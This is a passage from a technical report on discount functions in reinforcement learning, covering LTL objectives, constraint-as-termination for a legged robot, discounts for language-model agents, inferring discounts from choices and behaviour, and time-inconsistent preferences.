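Some designers prefer to state a goal as a rule and derive the rewards and discounts from it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules, with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Each infinite trajectory either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, and the agent aims to maximise the probability of satisfying it. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses three standard control problems this way. A cart must always keep its pole up, a car must eventually reach the top of a hill, and a pendulum must eventually stay up forever.

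A program first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trajectory and keeps track of progress. If a robot must call an adult whenever a baby wakes up, for example, the automaton records whether the baby has woken. Pairing each state of the environment with a state of the automaton gives an enlarged process in which the agent doesn't need to remember anything else. Some of these pairs are accepting, and a trajectory satisfies the formula when it visits accepting states infinitely often. (The automaton may also contain a few choices, which the agent makes as extra actions.)

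This goal satisfies the affine recursion, but the resulting rewards are useless. A finite beginning doesn't affect the utility, so u(t·h) = u(h) for every transition t. Every transition therefore has reward 0 and discount 1, and the rewards add up to 0 whatever the agent does. This happens because horizon continuity fails. A policy that visits accepting states for n steps and then stops has utility 0 for every n, but one that visits them forever has utility 1.

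Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, approximate the goal with two discounts. An accepting state has a reward of 1 − γ_B and a discount of γ_B. Every other state has a reward of 0 and a discount of γ, which is much closer to 1. The recursion is then

u = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B u(h) in an accepting state, and u = γu(h) in any other state.

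To see why this works, first set γ = 1. Only accepting states then change the return, and a trajectory that visits them k times has a return of 1 − γ_Bᵏ. This return is 1 when k is infinite, and for any fixed finite k it approaches 0 as γ_B approaches 1. The average return over trajectories therefore approaches the probability of infinitely many visits, which is the probability of satisfying the formula.

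Bozkurt and colleagues keep γ slightly below 1 so that the learner has a unique set of values to find. This reduces the return a little between visits. If n other states come between one accepting state and the next, a trajectory that satisfies the formula has a return of

(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_Bγⁿ).

The return approaches 1 as 1 − γ becomes small compared with 1 − γ_B, which their theorem requires. They used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments, so 1 − γ was a thousandth of 1 − γ_B. With these values and ten other states between visits, the return is about 0.99.

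A constant discount gives very different values. Suppose one policy is certain to visit an accepting state on every eleventh step, while another has a 50% chance of visiting one at every step and a 50% chance of never visiting one at all. The first policy is better because it satisfies the formula with probability 1, while the second satisfies it with probability 0.5.

| Discounts | Certain, every eleventh step | 50% chance, every step |
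|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 in accepting states, 0.99999 elsewhere | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| True probability | 1 | 0.5 |

Raising the constant discount doesn't help, because the return then approaches the share of time spent in accepting states, which is one eleventh for the better policy. A constant discount with this reward measures how often the agent visits accepting states, but the formula only requires that the visits never stop. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) likewise calls an earlier scheme with a constant reward and a constant discount technically flawed.

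Bozkurt and colleagues tested the two discounts on small grids where a robot slips sideways on 20% of its moves. In one grid, the robot had to reach a safe square and stay there without entering unsafe squares. The shortest route carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe square. After 100,000 episodes, the learned policy took a longer route that almost surely avoided them. In the other grid, the robot had to go back and forth between a baby and its charger, avoid a danger zone and notify an adult if the baby woke. The automaton for this task had 47 states, which gave the enlarged process 940 states. The learned policy followed the rules. They did not compare the two discounts with another method in either test.

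### Criticism of the two discounts

Some later papers set γ to 1, which removes the loss between visits. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the values satisfying the Bellman equation are then no longer unique. In its example, the agent chooses between an accepting state and a non-accepting state, and stays in whichever it enters. The value V of the accepting state must satisfy V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V, so it is 1. For the non-accepting state the equation is V = V, which any number satisfies. If a learner gives the non-accepting state a value of 2, the learner will choose that state and violate the formula.

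Xuan and colleagues prove that the values become unique again if the designer sets them to 0 wherever the agent is trapped among non-accepting states. She can do this if she knows where those traps are, but in an unknown environment the learner has to discover them. The original scheme avoids the problem because its γ is below 1. Bozkurt and colleagues had already warned about γ = 1.

The objection by Yang and colleagues applies to every method. They consider an agent in a state with two actions. One of them leads to the goal with a small probability p on each attempt, the other leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Until it has left the state at least once, it can't tell which action is which. To choose well with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

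log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

attempts. For δ = 0.1 this is 16 attempts when p is 0.1 and 1,609 when p is 0.001. Since p may be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of attempts is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't settled within a fixed number of steps. For formulas that are, such as "stay up for the next 100 steps", they show that a guarantee is possible.

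They also ran Bozkurt and colleagues' algorithm on this example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. The number of samples it needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that the discounted objective is learnable for any fixed pair of discounts, so the difficulty would lie in choosing the discounts. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. How close it has to be depends on the environment. Suppose an action reaches the goal with probability p = 0.00001 at each step. Repeating it satisfies "eventually reach the goal and stay there" with probability 1, but at γ = 0.99999 its return is only about 0.5. An agent maximizing return would instead take a gamble with an immediate 60% chance of reaching the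 goal.

One response is to let the discount change during learning. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates each formula into a reward whose long-run average has the same optimal policies. It then approaches those policies by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems. The guarantee holds in the limit, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' proof that no guarantee is possible after a fixed number of samples. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) instead changes the goal by attaching discounts to the temporal operators, so satisfying "eventually" late counts for less than satisfying it early. Optimal policies may need infinite memory when the operators have different discounts, so the paper gives them all the same discount.

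### Safety limits as partial terminations

A designer can also use the discount to enforce limits, such as a maximum torque on a robot's joints. *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) does this for Solo-12, a four-legged robot. Whenever the robot breaks a limit, the method treats the task as ending with probability δ. In practice the simulator keeps running, and the learner multiplies both the current reward and the discount by 1 − δ. A violation therefore reduces the reward the robot would have received from that step on by a fraction δ.

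For each limit, δ is

p × (size of the violation)/(largest recent violation),

capped at p, and the method uses the largest δ among all the limits. For hard limits, such as knocking the robot's knees or base against something, p is 1. For soft limits, such as torque, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. If the ordinary discount is 0.99, p is 0.25 and the violation is half the largest recent one, δ is 0.125 and the combined discount is about 0.87.

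The "largest recent violation" is a moving average over training data, so the discount for a given transition changes as the robot improves. With p at 0.25, exceeding the torque limit by 0.3 newton-metres gives a δ of 0.025 when the largest recent excess is 3 newton-metres, and 0.125 when it falls to 0.6, so the goal becomes stricter during training. No fixed preference over trajectories corresponds to this discount, which makes it a training device.

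Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four methods on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each. The robot earned rewards for following speed commands and had to stay within more than 60 limits.

| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| *CaT* | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, a method that adds penalties to the learning objective | 593.2 | 8% |
| *CaT* with p = 1 for every limit | 0 | – |
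| Full termination at any violation | 0 | – |

Full termination is the most direct way to specify that the robot must never break a limit, but the robot learned nothing from it. Chane-Sane and colleagues think this is probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it receives no reward or feedback from which to learn. The two failed variants are stronger evidence for partial endings than the comparison with N-P3O, because they use the same learning algorithm as *CaT* and differ only in how δ is set. Chane-Sane and colleagues reproduced N-P3O themselves from earlier work, and had to turn some of its limits into rewards before it would learn.

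Each version was tested on the real robot in 160 attempts across stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. One version succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. In another, following the speed commands was a limit instead of a source of reward. That version succeeded in 90.6% of attempts, mostly because it climbed stairs sideways better, but it exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. A version that enforced natural-looking posture everywhere, including on the obstacles, succeeded in only 34.4% of attempts. Some limits that make sense on flat ground, such as keeping the body level, are incompatible with climbing.

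*CaT* assumes that no reward is negative, because otherwise a robot expecting negative rewards would break limits to avoid them. Chane-Sane and colleagues say that this loses no generality, since a designer can add a constant to rewards that have a lower bound. That is true of the task without limits, where the discount is fixed, but once limits are added, the size of the constant affects how strictly the robot obeys them. Suppose the robot earns 0.2 per step on average, so that its future rewards are worth 20 at a discount of 0.99. A violation with a δ of 0.125 reduces that value by 2.5. If the designer first adds 1 to every reward, the future rewards are worth 120 and the same violation reduces their value by 15. Earlier work that Chane-Sane and colleagues build on uses this effect deliberately, and shows that with full termination and a large enough constant, the learned policy satisfies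 the limits.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the exponential factor described earlier. If the penalty strength is fixed, a given violation gets the same factor throughout training, but that factor never reaches 0. A designer who wants an absolute prohibition can get a factor of 0 from *CaT*, but the factor for a given smaller violation then changes during training.

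### Small changes and shorter steps

Discounts near 1 are hard to choose by hand. Pitis points out that raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady reward by more than 10%, from 100 to 111 for a reward of 1 per step. Few people could say which of the two discounts matches what they want.

The right discount also depends on the length of a step, just as an option's discount depends on how many steps the option takes. Solo-12 chooses 50 actions per second. If it chose 100, its discount of 0.99 would have to become √0.99, or about 0.995. Every discount except 0 and 1 needs this correction, and so do partial terminations. With a δ of 0.02 per step, a one-second violation leaves 36% of the future's weight at 50 steps per second, but only 13% at 100.

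Pitis therefore suggests asking people about long-run totals instead of single discounts. Under a given policy, a state's weight is the sum of the discounts on every future visit to it. The policy's value is the sum of each state's weight times its reward, so a small change in one weight has a small effect on the value. The weights also depend less on how finely the designer divides time. But they describe one policy in one environment, so she would have to specify them again whenever either changes.

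### Agents built on language models

The experiments above used grids, simulated robots and one real robot, and none trained a language model. The algebra still applies to a language-model agent that works on a problem step by step and decides when to submit an answer, because submitting terminates the episode. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the agent is choosing only between submitting now and working for one more step first.

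| Chance of a correct answer now | Chance after one more step | Value of one more step, discount 0.95 | Value of one more step, cost 0.05 and no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 0.893 | 0.89 |
| 2% | 5% | 0.0475 | 0 |

When the agent has a 90% chance of being right, submitting at once is worth 0.9 and is the better choice under either the discount or the fixed penalty for delay. At 2%, submitting is worth 0.02. The agent then does better to keep working under the discount, but under the fixed penalty it does better to submit an answer that is almost certainly wrong. A designer should prefer the discount if she wants the agent to keep trying on hard problems, and the penalty if she wants it to stop wasting computation on them. If she instead gives a bonus of 0.05 for each step of work, with no discount and no step limit, the agent does best never to submit.

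These numbers concern which behaviour is optimal, not how easily an agent learns it. In *CaT*, full termination expressed the limits most directly, but the robot learned nothing from it. Finding out whether a varying discount makes a language model agent easier or harder to train requires training the same model on the same tasks and changing only the discount.

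## Can the discount be inferred from choices or behaviour?

An observer can calculate every reward and discount from a person's choices if that person is willing to compare gambles over any trajectories. Choices between futures that start in the same state reveal less. The person's behaviour in a single environment reveals nothing about the discount unless the observer already knows something about the person's rewards.

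### From break-even gambles to discounts

Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm for preferences that satisfy the four axioms of expected utility and Temporal γ-Indifference. It uses only very short trajectories: the empty one, each transition on its own, and each transition twice in a row. It has four steps:

1. Sort these trajectories from worst to best.
2. For each one, find the break-even probability p at which a gamble with chance p of the best trajectory and 1 − p of the worst is exactly as good.
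3. Subtract the empty trajectory's p from every other p. The results are utilities, and the utility of a single transition is its reward.
4. Calculate each discount from the utility of the repeated transition.

The last step follows from the affine recursion. Since u(t) = r(t), repeating t gives u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)u(t) = [1 + γ(t)]u(t), and so

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

For the business owner, selling half her stake has a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.5, and the repair has a reward of −1 and a discount of 1. Suppose the observer doesn't know these numbers and asks only about gambles.

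| Trajectory | Break-even chance of the best | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sell, then sell again | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sell | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0 |
| Repair | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Repair, then repair again | 0 | −0.4 |

The discounts are 0.6/0.4 − 1 = 0.5 for the sale and (−0.4)/(−0.2) − 1 = 1 for the repair. The rewards are a fifth of the original ones, which is only a change of scale.

The formula fails when r(t) is 0. Suppose the owner can give half her stake to her sister, or simply wait. Both have a reward of 0, with discounts of 0.5 and 1. Doing either of them once or twice is exactly as good as nothing, so the formula gives 0/0 for both. The observer needs to put something valuable after the transition. For any transition k with a nonzero reward,

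γ(t) = [u(t·k) − r(t)]/r(k).

On the original scale, a gift followed by a sale is worth 1 and a wait followed by a sale is worth 2, and these values give the right discounts. If every transition has a reward of 0, all trajectories are equally good, so any discount fits.

A reward close to 0 also makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose t has a utility of 0.05 and a discount of 0.9, so that u(t·t) is 0.095. If the observer measures 0.105 instead, the formula gives a discount of 1.1. The observer can get a more reliable estimate by putting t in front of two futures with very different utilities. If those utilities differ by 0.8, an error of 0.01 in the measured utility of t followed by one of the futures changes the estimated discount by only about 0.013. This method also works for transitions that can't happen twice in a row, such as the jump from the high path to the middle one in the Cliff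 Example.

Bowling and colleagues call their algorithm efficient because its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions. Answering its questions would still be hard work for a person. With 100 transitions there are 201 trajectories, and finding each break-even probability to within 0.01 takes about seven questions, or roughly 1,400 in total. Sorting them adds more questions, although the calculation requires only the best and worst trajectories. The printed search for the break-even probability also moves it in the wrong direction, which ordinary bisection would avoid.

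### Choices within one state

The algorithm needs comparisons between trajectories that start in different places, but an agent in an environment only chooses between futures that start where it is. The derivation below, which was done for this report and isn't in the papers, shows what such choices can't determine.

Pick a positive number c(s) for each state, and multiply the utility of every future that starts in s by c(s). Write u for the old utilities and u′ for the new ones. For a transition from s to s′ followed by h,

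u′(t·h) = c(s)[r + γu(h)] = c(s)r + γ[c(s)/c(s′)]u′(h).

Multiplying the utility of every option in state s, including gambles, by the same positive number c(s) changes the reward to c(s)r and the discount to γ(s, a, s′)c(s)/c(s′). The agent makes the same choices as before because its ranking of the options in each state is unchanged.

Suppose a courier alternates between a depot and a town. Her discount is 0.9 on the way to the town and 0.4 on the way back. Take c = 2 for the depot and c = 3 for the town.

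| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Discount, depot to town | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Discount, town to depot | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| In the depot: a tip of 1 now | 1 | 2 |
| In the depot: a tip of 1 in the town next | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| In the town: a tip of 1 now | 1 | 3 |
| In the town: a tip of 1 at the depot next | 0.4 | 1.2 |

In both versions she would give up 90% of a tip at the depot to get a full one in the town, and 40% of a tip in the town to get a full one at the depot. Nothing she does on her rounds can show whether her discount varies or is a constant 0.6.

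Her choices do determine the product of the discounts around the loop, which is 0.36 in both versions. On any cycle, each c(s) appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. If the agent can get from every state to every other, these products are all we can infer about the discounts from choices within states. Such choices are therefore consistent with a constant discount γ exactly when the product around every cycle of n transitions is γⁿ.

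The Cliff Example fails this test. Staying on a path is a cycle of length one, so the discounts of 0.5 on the high path and 0.875 on the middle path are fixed, and no single constant equals both. The discounts of the jumps are not fixed, because doubling all utilities on the middle path changes the discount of the jump into it from 0.9 to 0.45 and the discount of the jump out of it from 0.9 to 1.8 without changing any choice on any path.

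Settling the rest requires comparing differences across states. For example, before a coin flip decides whether the courier starts at the depot or in the town, the observer could ask her in which case she would rather have a tip of 1. Chance can also help if one accepts Pitis's form of dynamic consistency, which requires the same discount for every next state. If one action can lead to x or y, and later choices matter in both, then c(x) must equal c(y).

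### Asking about long-run weights

Pitis suggests asking people for a state's long-run weight, which is the discounted number of visits to it, counting the present one. This also helps an observer infer a discount near 1, because a small change in such a discount changes the weight a lot. Suppose an agent always stays in one state, and someone says that the state's weight is 105. If she is within 5% of the truth, her discount is between about 0.990 and 0.991. To be as accurate when stating the discount directly, she would have to get the third decimal place right.

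State-wise rescaling also changes some of these weights. Starting from the depot, the depot's weight is 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56, in both versions of the courier's preferences, but the town's weight is 1.41 in the original and 0.94 in the rescaled version. The courier's choices could confirm her answer about returning to the depot, but not her answer about the town. Pitis cites evidence that people store predictions of this kind, but he didn't test whether people can report them.

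### Behaviour without questions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain behaviour from that behaviour alone. This requires a behavioural model, which is a rule for how an agent with a given reward acts. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the most common models assume that the agent acts optimally or nearly so, with better actions more likely than worse ones. Each of these models includes a discount.

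Economists study the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two fields and show that they use the same formula for the probability of an action:

π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing as usual, and σ sets how random the choices are. Economists attribute the randomness to things that influence the person but that the observer can't see. The values satisfy

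Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ),

where the sum runs over the actions available in s.

The behaviour doesn't reveal the discount. If the reward is r(s, a) = σ log π(a|s), using the observed probabilities, and V is 0 in every state, then Q(s, a) = r(s, a) and V(s) = σ log Σ π(a|s) = σ log 1 = 0, as assumed. The discount multiplies only 0, so this reward explains the behaviour at every discount, constant or varying. For example, if σ is 1 and someone takes one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, rewards of −0.22 and −1.61 explain those choices whether she is patient or not. Perfectly optimal behaviour doesn't reveal the discount either, since the optimizing MDP exists for every constant discount below 1.

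Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. To imitate someone in familiar situations, a reward only has to predict what she does. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved route quality by 16–24%. That improvement doesn't show that the model found what travellers want. Economists more often want to predict behaviour in new conditions. Gillingham and others estimated the preferences of Danish car buyers to predict the effects of cutting a very high tax on new cars, a change with little precedent in the data. Cars last for years, so those effects depend partly on how much buyers discount later costs.

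Observing the agent under new conditions can also supply the missing information. In the Cliff Example, the true preferences and the optimizing MDP with γ = 0.9 lead to the same behaviour until a fence blocks the way off the middle path. An observer who saw the agent both before and after the fence was added could therefore rule out the optimizing MDP's rewards.

### Assuming the wrong discount

A common workaround is to assume a discount and infer only the reward. The assumption is easy to get wrong. Skalse and Abate note that estimates of how much people discount vary fairly widely. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proves that under nearly all behavioural models, a wrong discount removes any guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies.

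The 2024 paper measures the error as a distance between two rewards, from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards, after standardising them to remove differences that don't affect the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 4 that if the assumed discount differs from the true one at all, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below any bound smaller than 0.5. This holds for all the common behavioural models, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

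Even a small error in the assumed discount can lead to an arbitrarily large error when the inferred rewards are evaluated at the true discount. This is because of a change to the rewards called potential shaping, which can add reward at one step and subtract it at the next without affecting choices at the assumed discount. Suppose someone's true discount is 0.99, and action A is worth 1 more to her than action B. An observer assumes a discount of 0.98. A reward that also adds 980 for taking A and subtracts 1,000 on the following step explains her behaviour equally well, because at the assumed discount the change is worth 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0. At the true discount it is worth 980 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −10, so B now looks better by 9. If the assumed discount were 0.989, a change ten times as large would produce the same error.

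By contrast, a wrong assumption about σ is harmless, since it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards.

Theorem 4 is a worst-case result, and it is less alarming than it sounds for two reasons. First, it compares the true and inferred rewards at the same discount, but an observer who keeps using the inferred reward with the discount she assumed still reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, at least in the original environment. Second, the theorem allows any reward, including implausibly large loans. Skalse and Abate say restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, provided the true one is still among them.

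An observer who knows that the only reward is a prize of unknown size can still make a milder error by assuming the wrong discount. Suppose a person is indifferent between 5 units now and the prize ten steps later. If her discount is 0.9, the prize is worth 14.3 on arrival, but an observer who assumes 0.95 infers 8.4. Both descriptions fit her indifference. If the prize instead arrives after two steps, it is worth 11.6 to her now, but the observer calculates 7.5. Offered 9 now, she waits for the prize, while the observer predicts that she takes the 9. This error approaches zero as the assumed discount approaches 0.9.

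### Inferring both together

Pitis proposes that inverse reinforcement learning should look for a reward and a discount function together, but leaves testing whether this helps in practice to later work. Others have taken the smaller step of treating a constant discount as unknown. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) takes the discount as given in its simplest version, but notes that it can be given a prior distribution instead. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the set of all reward-horizon pairs that fit an expert's behaviour, where the horizon depends on the discount.

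With unrestricted rewards, that set contains a reward for every discount, as the σ log π(a|s) example shows. A prior can favour one discount over another only because the rewards that go with it seemed more plausible before any behaviour was observed. According to Skalse and Abate, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a general preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate a reward from a behavioural model using a single dataset.

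Joint inference can work when the observer knows more about the reward. In the prize example, suppose she learns that the person is indifferent between 5 now and the prize after ten steps, and between 11.6 now and the same prize after two steps. The eight extra steps multiply the prize's present value by 5/11.6, or 0.43. If the discount is the same at every step, it is the eighth root of 0.43, or 0.9, and the prize is worth 14.3.

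If the discount can vary, the two answers show only that the discounts of those eight steps multiply to 0.43. One step with a discount of 0.43 and seven with a discount of 1 would fit equally well. To find each step's discount, the observer has to move the prize one step at a time, which takes nine indifferences instead of two.

Even then, the observer can't tell a person's patience from her beliefs. Someone who doesn't discount but thinks there is a 10% chance at each step that the prize will be cancelled makes the same choices as someone with a discount of 0.9 who is sure it will arrive. Rawat and Rust include beliefs among the things economists try to infer, along with rewards and the discount. In this example, choices alone can't separate beliefs from discounting, so the observer has to ask the person how likely she thinks a cancellation is, or tell her the odds beforehand.

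## Which attitudes to time does the form still rule out?

A transition-dependent discount can vary with what happens during a step, but not with how far that step is from the present. The affine recursion therefore cannot represent people whose plans reverse merely because time passes. It also cannot represent fixed-weight sums of objectives with different discounts, or goals that depend on past events the state doesn't record.

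### $100 or $110

Suppose someone can have $100 in 100 days or $110 in 101 days. She chooses the $110, since one more day hardly matters after such a long wait. But when she can choose again on day 100, she takes the $100. Lattimore and Hutter report in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) that many people reverse their choice in this way when the delays are 30 and 31 days.

Hyperbolic discounting produces this pattern. It multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + κd), where a larger κ means more impatience. With κ = 0.2, the two sums have these values:

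| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 one day later |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.76 | 5.19 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 91.67 |

She changes her mind when the $100 is less than five days away. An extra day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by 0.83 if it starts now, but by 0.99 if it starts in 100 days. *Being serious about non-commitment* describes this as a discount rate that declines over time. With a constant rate, how far away two plans are doesn't affect which is better, so the passage of time can't reverse the choice.

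Transition-dependent discounts can't produce the reversal either, even if they vary. Let γ₁ to γ₁₀₀ be the discounts for the first hundred days of waiting, all positive, and let γ₁₀₁ be the discount for the extra day. If she values each dollar equally, the $100 is worth γ₁ × … × γ₁₀₀ × 100 at the start, and the $110 is worth γ₁ × … × γ₁₀₀ × γ₁₀₁ × 110. The first hundred discounts cancel, so she prefers the $110 exactly when γ₁₀₁ is above 100/110, or about 0.909. On day 100 she compares 100 with γ₁₀₁ × 110, which gives the same condition, so her choice doesn't reverse.

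### A clock in the state

The discount can still depend on the date if the state includes the date. Suppose a second person has a discount of (5 + k)/(6 + k) for the step from day k to day k + 1. On day 0, the product of her first d discounts is 5/(5 + d), which equals 1/(1 + 0.2d), so her weights are the same as the first person's. Both prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, and both prefer $110 on day 101 to $100 on day 100. On day 100, the second person still has a discount of 0.99 for the step to day 101, so the $110 is worth about $109 to her and she waits. A researcher can't distinguish these two people with a survey on a single day and has to ask them again later.

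Lattimore and Hutter consider agents that may use a new set of weights at each time step. They prove (Theorem 13) that such an agent's plans stay the same in every environment exactly when its later weights are proportional to its original weights on all the rewards still to come. The break-even point between a reward at time t₁ and another at time t₂ depends on the ratio of their weights, so that ratio must never change if the plans are to stay the same. The original weights can follow any pattern.

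If the weights depend only on the delay, however, the discount must be constant. A reward d steps away has weight w(d). One step later, a reward that was d + 1 steps away is d steps away, so the test requires w(d + 1) = γw(d) with the same γ for every d. Robert Strotz obtained this result in 1955.

An agent that ignores everything after a fixed date passes the test, with a discount of 1 until that date and 0 when it arrives. An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead fails. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop at once for a reward of 1/2 or move on, and the reward for stopping rises to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. If the agent counts only the current reward and the next one, it always plans to stop on the next step, so it never stops and earns nothing. With a constant discount of 0.9, the agent stops at the third step, where the discounted reward peaks at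 0.81 × 3/4, or about 0.61.

A discount that depends on the date of a step is different from patience that changes with the date. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023), the agent has a new discount at each time step and applies it to the whole future. Suppose the discount is 0.95 on day 1 and 0.8 on day 2, and the agent can choose between 100 on day 3 and 110 on day 4. On day 1 it prefers the 110, because 0.95 × 110 = 104.5. On day 2 it prefers the 100, because 0.8 × 110 = 88. If 0.95 and 0.8 were instead the discounts for the steps that start on days 1 and 2, neither would affect the choice between days 3 and 4.

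That paper treats the agent at each time step as a separate player in a game, as Lattimore and Hutter do. They look for an equilibrium in which no player would gain by changing its own action. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and then choose either 3 on the second step, or 1 on the second step and 3 on the third. Today its weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, but tomorrow its weights for the last two will be 3 and 1. By today's weights, the last plan is best, worth 9 compared with 8 for taking the 4. But tomorrow the agent would take the 3 instead, for a total worth only 5 by today's weights, so an agent that foresees this takes the 4 now.

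Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an equilibrium always exists under their assumptions, but there may be several. The agent that looks two steps ahead has one equilibrium in which it stops at once for 1/2 and another in which it stops on the second step for 2/3. They consider this ambiguity another reason to use consistent discounts.

### Objectives with different discounts

Combining consistent preferences can create an inconsistency. Suppose two people with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 per step share an income and average their valuations. A unit of income n steps away is then worth (0.9ⁿ + 0.5ⁿ)/2.

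| Steps away | Weight | Discount for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.806 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 0.841 |
| 4 | 0.359 | 0.865 |

The one-step discount rises towards 0.9 because the impatient person places almost no value on distant income. This discount depends on distance from the present, so the sum is not memoryless. The couple prefers 125 in four steps, which they value at 44.9, to 100 in three, which they value at 42.7. Three steps later, the 100 is available immediately and the 125 is one step away. If they again give each other equal weight, they value the 125 at only 87.5 and take the 100.

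Pitis's *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* gives a similar example with one person. Each day she either works, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, or plays, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. She adds the discounted total for work to the discounted total for play.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
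| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

She plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow she has the same four plans with the same values, so she plays again. She ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis then asks whether another way of combining objectives could avoid this. He makes the following assumptions:

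- The individual preferences and the combined preferences all satisfy the expected utility axioms and dynamic consistency.
- If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, the combined preferences are indifferent too. This is Pareto indifference.
- The method works for any individual preferences, including those with different discounts.
- Every individual's preferences make a difference to the result.

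His Theorem 4 states that no method satisfies all of these assumptions, provided there are three policies of which none is a mixture of the other two. The proof starts from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. By that theorem, expected utility and Pareto indifference make the combined utility a constant plus a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with the same weights w₁ and w₂ in every state. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences in the two individuals' utilities between two later policies. Before an action, the combined difference is w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂. Dynamic consistency requires a combined discount γ for which

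w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂ = γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂).

Since Δ₁ and Δ₂ can vary independently and neither weight is 0, both γ₁ and γ₂ must equal γ. So no combination with fixed weights is consistent if the individuals have different discounts.

One solution is to impose a common discount on everyone. Harsanyi's theorem already requires everyone to use the same probabilities, and Pitis leaves open whether an "objective" time preference could play a similar role. His own remedy keeps the different discounts and lets the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while another day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so she now keeps to her plan.

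The state needs one extra number per objective, far less than a record of the whole trajectory. At each step, the agent multiplies this number by the ratio of the objective's own discount to the combined discount. The combined discount isn't determined, because it changes all the weights by the same factor and so doesn't affect choices. Pitis mentions using the highest individual discount, but calls the choice a normative question and leaves it unanswered.

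The same weights can come from uncertainty instead of impatience. Suppose someone doesn't discount, but believes that a process continues at each step with probability either 0.9 or 0.5, and considers the two equally likely. Her weights on future rewards then match those in the couple's table. If the process survives three steps, Bayes' rule raises her confidence in 0.9 to 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125), or about 85%. Her discount for the next step is now 0.841, as she had expected, so she still waits for the 125. Pitis's rule would give the couple the same 85% and 15% after three steps. The inconsistency therefore comes from going back to equal weights, not from a discount that rises with distance.

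### Goals that depend on earlier actions

The goal of taking different actions in two states, from David Abel and others (2021), violates memorylessness for reasons that have nothing to do with impatience. Let t₁ and t₂ be the transitions in which it takes the first and the second action in the first state. Let A be the future in which it takes the second action in the second state, and B the future in which it takes the first. Then A should be better after t₁, and B should be better after t₂. The reward for each transition cancels when we compare the futures that follow it, so the recursion requires

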